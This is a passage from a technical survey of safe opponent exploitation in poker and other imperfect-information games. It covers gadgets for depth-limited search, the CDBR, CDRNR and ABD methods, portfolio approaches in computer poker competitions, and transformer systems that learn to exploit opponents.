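Both gadgets suit a player who wants a new strategy no worse than the old one, because they reveal whether the opponent can now do better. An RNR player accepts some extra exploitability and so needs to know exactly how much. Milec and colleagues show that both gadgets can give the wrong amount.

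In their example, chance picks a red or a green coin with equal probability. The opponent sees the colour and places the coin heads or tails up. The player sees nothing and can quit, for a result of 0, or play. The following payoffs reproduce the paper's totals:

| Coin | Player's result from playing |
|---|---|
| Red, heads | −4 |
| Red, tails | −1 |
| Green, heads | −2 |
| Green, tails | A win |

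The modelled opponent places the green coin tails up, which makes playing look attractive. The most damaging opponent always chooses heads, so the player's true worst case is an average loss of (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

The resolving gadget treats the four rows as separate entrances, each with weight 1/2. The opponent enters through the three that hurt the player, for a loss of (4 + 1 + 2)/2 = 3.5. This counts the red coin twice, as if it could be heads and tails at once. The max-margin gadget lets the opponent pick only one entrance, for a loss of 4/2 = 2, which leaves out the green coin. Rescaling the weights changes the losses to 1.75 and 4, which are also wrong.

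A player who overestimates the risk exploits the opponent too little, and one who underestimates it becomes more exploitable than p was meant to allow. Changing p doesn't always correct this. For each gadget, Milec and colleagues built a game in which that gadget fails. Each game has five actions that the player needs to cover the full range of trade-offs between gain and exploitability. With the unsuitable gadget, the player found only two of them, whatever the value of p.

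### Keeping the path back to the start

The solution, called the *full gadget*, keeps every part of the game that the program has already solved on the way to the current situation. The player's earlier choices stay fixed, but the free opponent can choose again from the beginning. Wherever the opponent leaves the path that play took, the value function estimates the result from that point. If the value function is exact, the free opponent's best result in this larger game gives the player's true exploitability.

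The drawback is that the game to be solved grows with every step. If each step adds a piece of the same size, ten steps require solving 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pieces, compared with 10 for ordinary search. Milec and colleagues consider this practical for short games such as poker and Goofspiel but not for long ones such as Stratego. They left open whether a gadget of constant size could measure the risk correctly.

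If the values and solutions are exact, CDRNR wins at least the value of the game against the model, and its exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times the gain, as before. But Theorem 1 still doesn't hold, even with the full gadget. CDRNR assumes equilibrium play beyond the depth limit even when the opponent is following the model, so another strategy with the same exploitability may gain more.

### Small games and SlumBot

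Milec and colleagues first tested the pure best-response version, CDBR, against an opponent who acts at random. The table shows how much of a true best response's gain each method achieved. The Goofspiel version has six cards per player and hides the bids. ABR is a reinforcement-learning method that must train a new response for each opponent.

| Game | Best equilibrium strategy | CDBR, 1 action ahead | CDBR, 3 actions | CDBR, 5 actions | ABR |
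|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 32.6% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 98% |
| Goofspiel | 45.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Searching deeper doesn't always help. Against some other opponents, a deeper search exploited an early mistake, which led play away from a part of the game where the opponent would have made a much larger mistake.

Against Leduc opponents produced by stopping CFR after a few iterations, CDRNR with a suitable p gained more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy, while its exploitability stayed close to zero. For most values of p, both its gain and exploitability were lower than those of an RNR computed for the whole game. In a small version of Liar's Dice, with one four-sided die per player, it matched the RNR for every p.

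The result in a large game is for CDBR only. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, Milec and colleagues played it against SlumBot, a publicly available program, using a copy of SlumBot's strategy provided by its author. CDBR considered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting all its chips. It won 1,774 (±137) thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response, a poker-specific method that looks one action ahead and then assumes both players call, won 1,388 (±150). The published figure for ABR is 1,259, with no margin of error given.

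SlumBot would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. The match shows how much a strong program can lose to a player that knows its strategy exactly, but CDBR had no protection if its model was wrong. Milec and colleagues reported no such match for CDRNR, so its safety in a game of this size remains untested.

### Mistakes beyond the depth limit

Because CDBR assumes good play beyond the depth limit, it can win less from the modelled opponent than an equilibrium strategy does. In one of Milec and colleagues' examples, the player and the opponent each show heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. If both show tails, the opponent may choose to pay 10 instead of 1. The modelled opponent shows tails a third of the time and always makes this choice, which a rational opponent never would.

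The best response is to show tails, which earns 10/3 on average. The equilibrium strategy shows each side half the time and earns 2. If CDBR's search stops before the payment, CDBR expects to win only 1 when both show tails, so it shows heads and earns 2/3, which is still above the game's value of 1/2.

In a 2025 paper, Milec and colleagues replaced the value function with a choice of complete strategies for the rest of the game, in a method called Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD). At the depth limit, the player and the free opponent each choose from a small *portfolio* of these strategies, and each pair of choices has a known payoff. An opponent who is following the model must continue with the model's strategy, so the search can account for mistakes that opponent makes after the depth limit.

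The idea of offering choices at the depth limit comes from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), which gave them to the opponent to approximate equilibrium play. It proved that, with enough choices, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium strategy for the full game. Similarly, ABD produces an exact RNR if the portfolios contain every deterministic strategy worth playing and the program has all the payoffs.

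Milec and colleagues first tested ABD in Battleships on a 2×2 board, where each player hides one ship that fills a single square. The opponent shoots at random but always leaves the top-left square until last, so the player should hide the ship there. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the average results were:

| Opponent moves searched | CDBR | ABD, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
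| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's table lists these figures as win rates, but 0.25 is the value of the game. It means winning 62.5% of games and losing 37.5%, which is the advantage of shooting first when both sides shoot at random. CDBR did no better than this until it searched three of the opponent's moves. ABD won every time with a portfolio of four strategies, each avoiding a different square. When Milec and colleagues varied p at a depth of two, ABD matched the RNR computed for the whole game.

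### What a small portfolio leaves out

Larger games have far too many strategies for a complete portfolio. Even on a 5×5 board with two small ships, a complete portfolio would need about 10^25 strategies. A free opponent limited to a few strategies may lack the one that would punish the player.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the free opponent's portfolio contains only "always rock" and "always paper". At p = 0, the solver should return the equilibrium strategy. Instead it returns a mix of two thirds paper and one third scissors, which wins an average of 1/3 per round against either strategy. A real opponent who always plays scissors would win an average of 2/3 per round against this mix, but the solver doesn't account for that loss because "always scissors" isn't in the portfolio.

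Milec and colleagues tested ABD in Leduc with a portfolio of only two strategies, one that always checks or folds and one that always bets or calls. ABD couldn't recover an unexploitable strategy at any p they tried. Even so, against both opponents tested, its trade-offs between gain and exploitability were closer overall to full RNR's than CDRNR's were.

They then set p to 1 and compared winnings in chips per hand. S1 only checks or folds in the first betting round and only bets or calls in the second, while S2 does the reverse. S3 and S4 are versions of S1 and S2 that fold in the second round when they can no longer raise.

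| Opponent | CDBR | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| S2 | 5 | 5 |
| S3 | 1 | 4.2 |
| S4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 random strategies, average | 2.475 (±0.016) | 2.536 (±0.015) |

CDBR's result of 1 against S1 and S3 equals what a player wins by betting immediately, because these opponents then fold and lose their one-chip ante. ABD finds that reaching the second round is worth more. But Milec and colleagues designed these opponents to make large mistakes late in the hand, and against the random strategies ABD won only about 2.5% more than CDBR.

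Milec and colleagues tested ABD in a large game, Battleships on a 5×5 board with two 2×2 ships, which has more than 10^50 possible sequences of play. The opponent again avoided shooting at the top-left corner, and ABD correctly placed a ship there. It searched two moves ahead with three strategies in its portfolio, and estimated the payoffs by playing out the rest of the game from each end point of the search. In a harder version, where the opponent occasionally shot at the corner, ABD placed the ship correctly 83% of the time with one playout per end point, and in all 100 runs with five. This shows that ABD can find one large weakness in a huge game, but they didn't report how exploitable ABD itself was there.

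### Using the model only to estimate the opponent's hand

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapts less to the opponent in order to stay safer. It uses the model only to estimate which hands the opponent is likely to hold at the start of the subgame. For example, if the modelled opponent bets too often with weak hands, the program can call more bets. But it still plans for the opponent to play well from then on, so it can't exploit one who will also fold too often after the next card.

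Their method, Safe Exploitation Search, weighs the average improvement for the estimated hands against the improvement in the worst case. A parameter α plays a role like that of p. The bound on how much exploitability the search can add is proportional to

1 / (1 − (2t + 1)·α)

where t is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability under near-equilibrium play. If the model never brings some hand into the subgame that an equilibrium player would, t is at least 1. With t = 1, the bound at α = 0.3 is ten times as large as at α = 0, and from α = 1/3 upwards there is no bound at all. The guarantee is therefore weakest for opponents who play very differently from equilibrium, who are often the most profitable ones to exploit.

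In Milec and colleagues' Leduc tests, the method was almost unexploitable but gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy. In a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors it gained nothing, because both players know everything that happened before each round, which leaves no hidden hands to estimate.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* describes a stricter method, OX-Search. OX-Search also uses the model to estimate the opponent's hands, but it accepts a new strategy only if no hand becomes more profitable for the opponent than it was against the player's original strategy. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the original, even if the model is wrong.

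How much this allows depends on the original strategy. If a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, an opponent who always plays scissors wins 1/4 per round on average. The player can switch to rock 1/2, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4, which is equally exploitable but wins 1/4 per round against that opponent. A player who starts at the exact equilibrium can't change strategy without becoming more exploitable.

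A safety proof doesn't show which construction will play best. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) compared several in Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, using search that aims for equilibrium play and has no opponent model. In Goofspiel, search without a protective gadget did well, while the max-margin gadget did poorly. The paper judged each method by its result against its toughest rival among the others, which only roughly indicates how much a determined opponent could win.

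## What have these methods done for poker programs in competition?

How much a program should risk in a competition depends partly on the scoring. The Annual Computer Poker Competition has used two rules, which Bard describes in his thesis. In a *total bankroll* event, the program with the highest average winnings against all the others finishes first. In an *instant runoff* event, the organisers calculate the same averages, remove the program with the lowest, and repeat the process with those that remain, so winnings from a weak opponent stop counting once that opponent is removed.

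In 2013 the Alberta group entered a different program in each limit hold'em event. The bankroll entry chose among several DBRs during the match, while the runoff entry played an approximate equilibrium strategy. The table shows each program's winnings in mb/h against the eight opponents that both faced.

| Opponent | Bankroll entry | Runoff entry |
|---|---|---|
| marv | −37 | 15 |
| zbot | −26 | 10 |
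| neo poker lab | −32 | −11 |
| littlerock | −11 | 22 |
| propokertools | −8 | 27 |
| HITSZ CS 13 | 159 | 157 |
| liacc | 527 | 390 |
| slugathorus | 617 | 441 |
| Average | 149 | 131 |

The bankroll entry lost to five of the eight opponents but still had a higher average than the runoff entry, because it won so much from liacc and slugathorus. Without those two opponents, the bankroll entry's average drops to 8 mb/h and the runoff entry's to 37 mb/h.

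Johanson gives a similar example from 2007. The winner of that year's event for total winnings lost to three of its ten opponents and averaged 114 mb/h. The runner-up beat all ten and averaged 112.

### Programs and professionals in 2007

Both of those programs came from the University of Alberta. The runner-up used a CFR strategy rather than an RNR, and so did the university's entries that finished first in the event for matches won and third in no-limit hold'em.

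The group prepared RNRs for Polaris, its program for the First Man-Machine Poker Championship. Polaris played four matches against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. In each match it played 500 hands against both at once, with the same cards at the two tables to reduce the effect of luck. A side had to finish at least 25 small bets ahead to win the match. Polaris had ten strategies available, including equilibrium approximations and RNRs.

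| Match | Strategy | Polaris's result (small bets) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pink, an equilibrium approximation | +7 | Tie |
| 2 | Orange, the slightly too aggressive program described earlier | +92.5 | Win |
| 3 | A choice among three strategies for each opponent | −82 | Loss |
| 4 | Pink | −57 | Loss |

Only the third match could have involved an RNR. The night before, the group used 1,000 hands from the first day to estimate which three strategies would do best against each professional, and a "coach" program switched among them during play. Johanson doesn't name the strategies, so it's unclear whether an RNR was used.

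Polaris lost 82 mb/h in that match, but the result would be weak evidence in any case, because the error over 500 duplicate hands is about 140 mb/h at the standard deviation Johanson gives for duplicate play.

### Preparing the responses before the match

A program that builds its model during a match has too few hands to fill in the model and too little time to compute a robust response. In 2013 Bard and colleagues proposed computing the responses beforehand and using the match only to estimate how much each one wins. They call this *implicit modelling* because the program never estimates how the opponent plays at any information set. With four responses, it estimates four quantities, however large the game is.

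The preparation had three steps:

1. For each of 13 programs in the logs of the 2010 competition, they computed a DBR. They adjusted Pmax until each response had an exploitability of about 100 mb/h in its abstract game.
2. They also kept the restricted opponent's strategy from each solution, which they call a *mimic*. It acts like the logged program where there are plenty of data and defends itself against the response elsewhere.
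3. They tested the responses against the mimics and selected a small *portfolio* of them.

A small portfolio has an advantage because a program with many responses spends longer finding out which one works. To choose the responses, Bard and colleagues scored each possible portfolio by the total it would win from all the mimics if the program always knew which response to use. They started with the best single response and repeatedly added the one that raised the score most.

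Suppose responses A, B and C win the following amounts from three mimics:

| Response | Mimic 1 | Mimic 2 | Mimic 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 280 | 20 | 600 |
| B | 290 | 290 | 10 | 590 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 150 | 240 |

The procedure picks A first. Adding B would then raise the score by only 10, because B beats the same mimics as A, while adding C would raise it by 130. The procedure therefore adds C next, even though B is much better on its own. It always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a portfolio of the same size. Bard and colleagues used it to choose four responses, and also tested a portfolio of all 13.

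### Learning during the match

The 2007 experiment with UCB1 played one response at a time and learned only about that one. Bard and colleagues instead played a weighted mixture of the whole portfolio, using a modified version of a learning algorithm called Exp4. Each response's weight is proportional to

exp(η·R_j)

where R_j is the estimated total that response j would have won so far, and η, set at 0.025, controls how quickly the weights react. No weight may fall below 2%.

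After each hand, the program updates its estimate for every response by reweighting the result, as in the earlier check on held-out hands. This works only if the mixture has some chance of taking any action that one of the responses would take, which the 2% minimum ensures.

The program also reduces the effect of luck by calculating what each response would have won with all the other private cards it could have held. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see its cards and so would have acted the same way. The calculation is slightly biased when the opponent's cards stay hidden, because the program can't rule out hands that contain one of those cards. It also counts what it would have lost by folding earlier in the hand.

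Poor learning can cost winnings, but whatever the weights are, the mixture's exploitability stays within about 100 mb/h in the abstract game.

Bard and colleagues tested the program in 3,000-hand matches against the mimics. The table gives average winnings in mb/h, first against the four mimics that match the small portfolio and then against all 13.

| Strategy | Four mimics | All 13 mimics |
|---|---|---|
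| Equilibrium approximation | 369 | 174 |
| One DBR to the pooled data of the four programs | 683 | 275 |
| Small portfolio, UCB | 680 | 275 |
| Large portfolio, modified Exp4 | 660 | 290 |
| Small portfolio, modified Exp4 | 733 | 293 |

The small portfolio did best, though it was level with the large one against all 13 mimics. It also won about a fifth more from the four mimics than its best single response did.

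The single DBR to pooled data never adapts, yet it achieved about 85% of the small portfolio's improvement over equilibrium play in both tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the common mistakes of past competitors, and much less from identifying the current opponent. The mimics are also favorable opponents for the responses, because both come from the same data.

### The re-run of the 2011 competition

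Bard and colleagues claim that their program, which they didn't enter, would have won the 2011 total bankroll event for limit hold'em. The group's entry, Hyperborean, came third with an average of 224 mb/h, behind Calamari with 276 and Sartre with 270.

After the competition, the organisers ran a server on which competitors could play against that year's programs. Bard and colleagues played their new program against the other entrants there, replaced Hyperborean's results with the new program's and recalculated the averages. They left out one entrant that failed to run on the server, but removing it didn't change the original ranking.

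With the small portfolio, the program averaged 317 mb/h (±5), well ahead of Calamari's 277 (±4). With the large portfolio it averaged 290 (±11), and its lead over Calamari's 275 (±5) wasn't statistically significant.

The test was fair in that all the responses came from 2010 data, but some of the opponents were familiar. Programs named Sartre, Slumbot, LittleRock and GGValuta appear in both years, and one of the four responses in the small portfolio targeted the 2010 LittleRock. The other teams also had no chance to prepare for the new program.

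Only Hyperborean's matches changed, so the published averages can be used to work out where the extra winnings came from. TellBot, the weakest entrant, averaged 45 mb/h less over its 17 opponents after the small portfolio replaced Hyperborean. It must therefore have lost about 765 mb/h more to the small portfolio than to Hyperborean, roughly half of the total improvement. The nine strongest opponents did slightly better against the small portfolio than against Hyperborean, by around 20 mb/h on average. The small portfolio would have won the bankroll event by taking more from weak opponents, which an instant runoff would have removed first.

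### Entries from 2012 to 2014

The group did enter programs of this kind in later years. Bard reports these results for limit hold'em bankroll events:

| Event | Entry | Place | Average (mb/h) | Best other program (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, 2012 | Portfolio of four DBRs and an equilibrium strategy | 4th of 11 | 7 | 29 |
| Two players, 2013 | Portfolio of four DBRs | 3rd of 13 | 175 | 200 |
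| Two players, 2014 | Portfolio of three DBRs and an equilibrium strategy | 3rd of 14 | 143 | 173 |
| Three players, 2013 | One DBR, no adaptation | 1st of 6 | 296 | 161 |
| Three players, 2014 | The same DBR | 1st of 5 | 194 | 138 |

All five entries used DBR, so they tell us nothing about how an RNR would have done.

In 2012 the averages were about a tenth of those in earlier years. Bard suggests that the programs had become hard to exploit, or that none adapted in time. The top three all used forms of CFR. The organisers responded by adding deliberately weak programs, called "chumps", to the two-player event. They also capped the winnings that counted from any one opponent at 750 mb/h, the amount a player loses by always folding, so that one broken program couldn't decide the event.

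The cap helped the Alberta entry in 2014, which would have come fifth without it. The entry won only 272 mb/h from one of the chumps, while a program called Slugathorus won 984. Bard suggests that the portfolio may not have covered enough kinds of opponent. This is a basic weakness of the approach, because the program can only choose among responses that someone prepared.

Programs could win these events without adapting. Marv Andersen's programs won the two-player bankroll event in 2011, 2013 and 2014 with fixed strategies, which he produced by training neural networks to imitate earlier winners. Bard couldn't explain why the imitations exploited weak opponents so well, since Andersen hadn't published the details. The organisers later dropped the event because they had no clear way to redesign it to reward adaptation.

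The three-player winner was also a fixed strategy, a DBR to the pooled data of all competitors from 2011 and 2012. Bard chose it partly because matches in 2013 lasted 1,000 hands, which left little time to learn. The group's runoff entry used a much larger abstraction but averaged less than the DBR against the same opponents, with 221 mb/h in 2013 and 143 mb/h in 2014. With three players, the DBR lacks the kind of safety guarantee that RNR provides in two-player games. In the group's tests, it lost about 10 mb/h against two of the runoff entries.

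### The programs that beat professionals

The best-known successes against human players came from playing close to equilibrium rather than exploiting a modelled opponent. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, describe DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus as near-equilibrium programs that treat every hand as a separate encounter. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, note that such programs reached superhuman play without adapting to particular opponents.

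A program can beat professionals this way because it profits from any mistake that loses to its strategy, without having to identify the mistake. A model would probably add little against experts. Even a million hands allowed only modest gains against Orange, and a professional can change style once a program starts to exploit a habit. The bankroll events were different because they included programs that lost hundreds of millibets per hand and often played the same way from year to year.

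### Learning to exploit from many opponents

Two systems from 2026 train a neural network against many opponents instead of computing a response to each one. Both use a transformer, a type of network that processes long sequences, and give it the record of earlier hands. The network learns during training how to adjust its play to that record, so it doesn't have to compute a new solution during a match.

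AlphaExploitem learns by trial and error. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions and a set of hand-written weak players. One of the weak players raises 95% of the time, and another nearly always folds. They tested it against the same weak players and others not used in training. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column is the average of the published figures for a best response to each opponent.

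| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, training opponents | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc hold'em, training opponents | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc hold'em, new opponents | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the record of earlier hands from the network cut its winnings by about half in Leduc hold'em and by more in Kuhn poker, so it was clearly using that record. Against the new Leduc opponents, it won about 60% of what a best response would have won. Almost all of the opponents played fixed strategies with large mistakes, which made them easier to exploit.

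StratFormer learns by imitation, and Caen and colleagues tested it only in Leduc hold'em. They made 50 training opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy, for instance so that it raised or called too often. In the first phase of training, the system played the equilibrium strategy and learned to predict the opponent's actions. In the second phase, it learned to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy was

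λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. The weight is 0.35 against a perfect opponent, about 0.22 at ε = 0.15, and 0 from ε = 0.40 upwards.

StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against 12 new opponents, and did better than equilibrium against eight of them. About two thirds of the total gain came from one opponent that raised far too often, and the average gain against the other 11 was 0.041. Against one opponent that called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium, apparently because it bluffed too much.

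The formula for λ limits StratFormer's risk much less than p limits an RNR's. It depends on how exploitable the opponent is, not on how exploitable StratFormer is, and it removes the equilibrium strategy entirely from the training target against opponents who look weak. A player who feigns a large weakness could therefore draw the network towards an unprotected best response. Even when λ is above 0, the target blends the equilibrium and the best response at each decision, much like the coin flip that RNR improves on. The target does not reward the network for finding a safer way to exploit the same mistake.

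Caen and colleagues also expect training against the equilibrium strategy to give some protection, reasoning that the best response to equilibrium play is equilibrium play. This isn't true in general, since always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors is also a best response to the equilibrium strategy.

Both papers test safety by playing the system against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc hold'em, and StratFormer did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy did. But an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so these results give at best a lower bound on exploitability, which neither paper calculates.

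In Leduc hold'em, the exploitability of the network's strategy would be easy to calculate, because once the record of earlier hands is fixed, the network's action probabilities form an ordinary strategy for the next hand. A player could therefore run Li and Huang's exact check before each hand and switch to the equilibrium strategy whenever the exploitability exceeded the limit.
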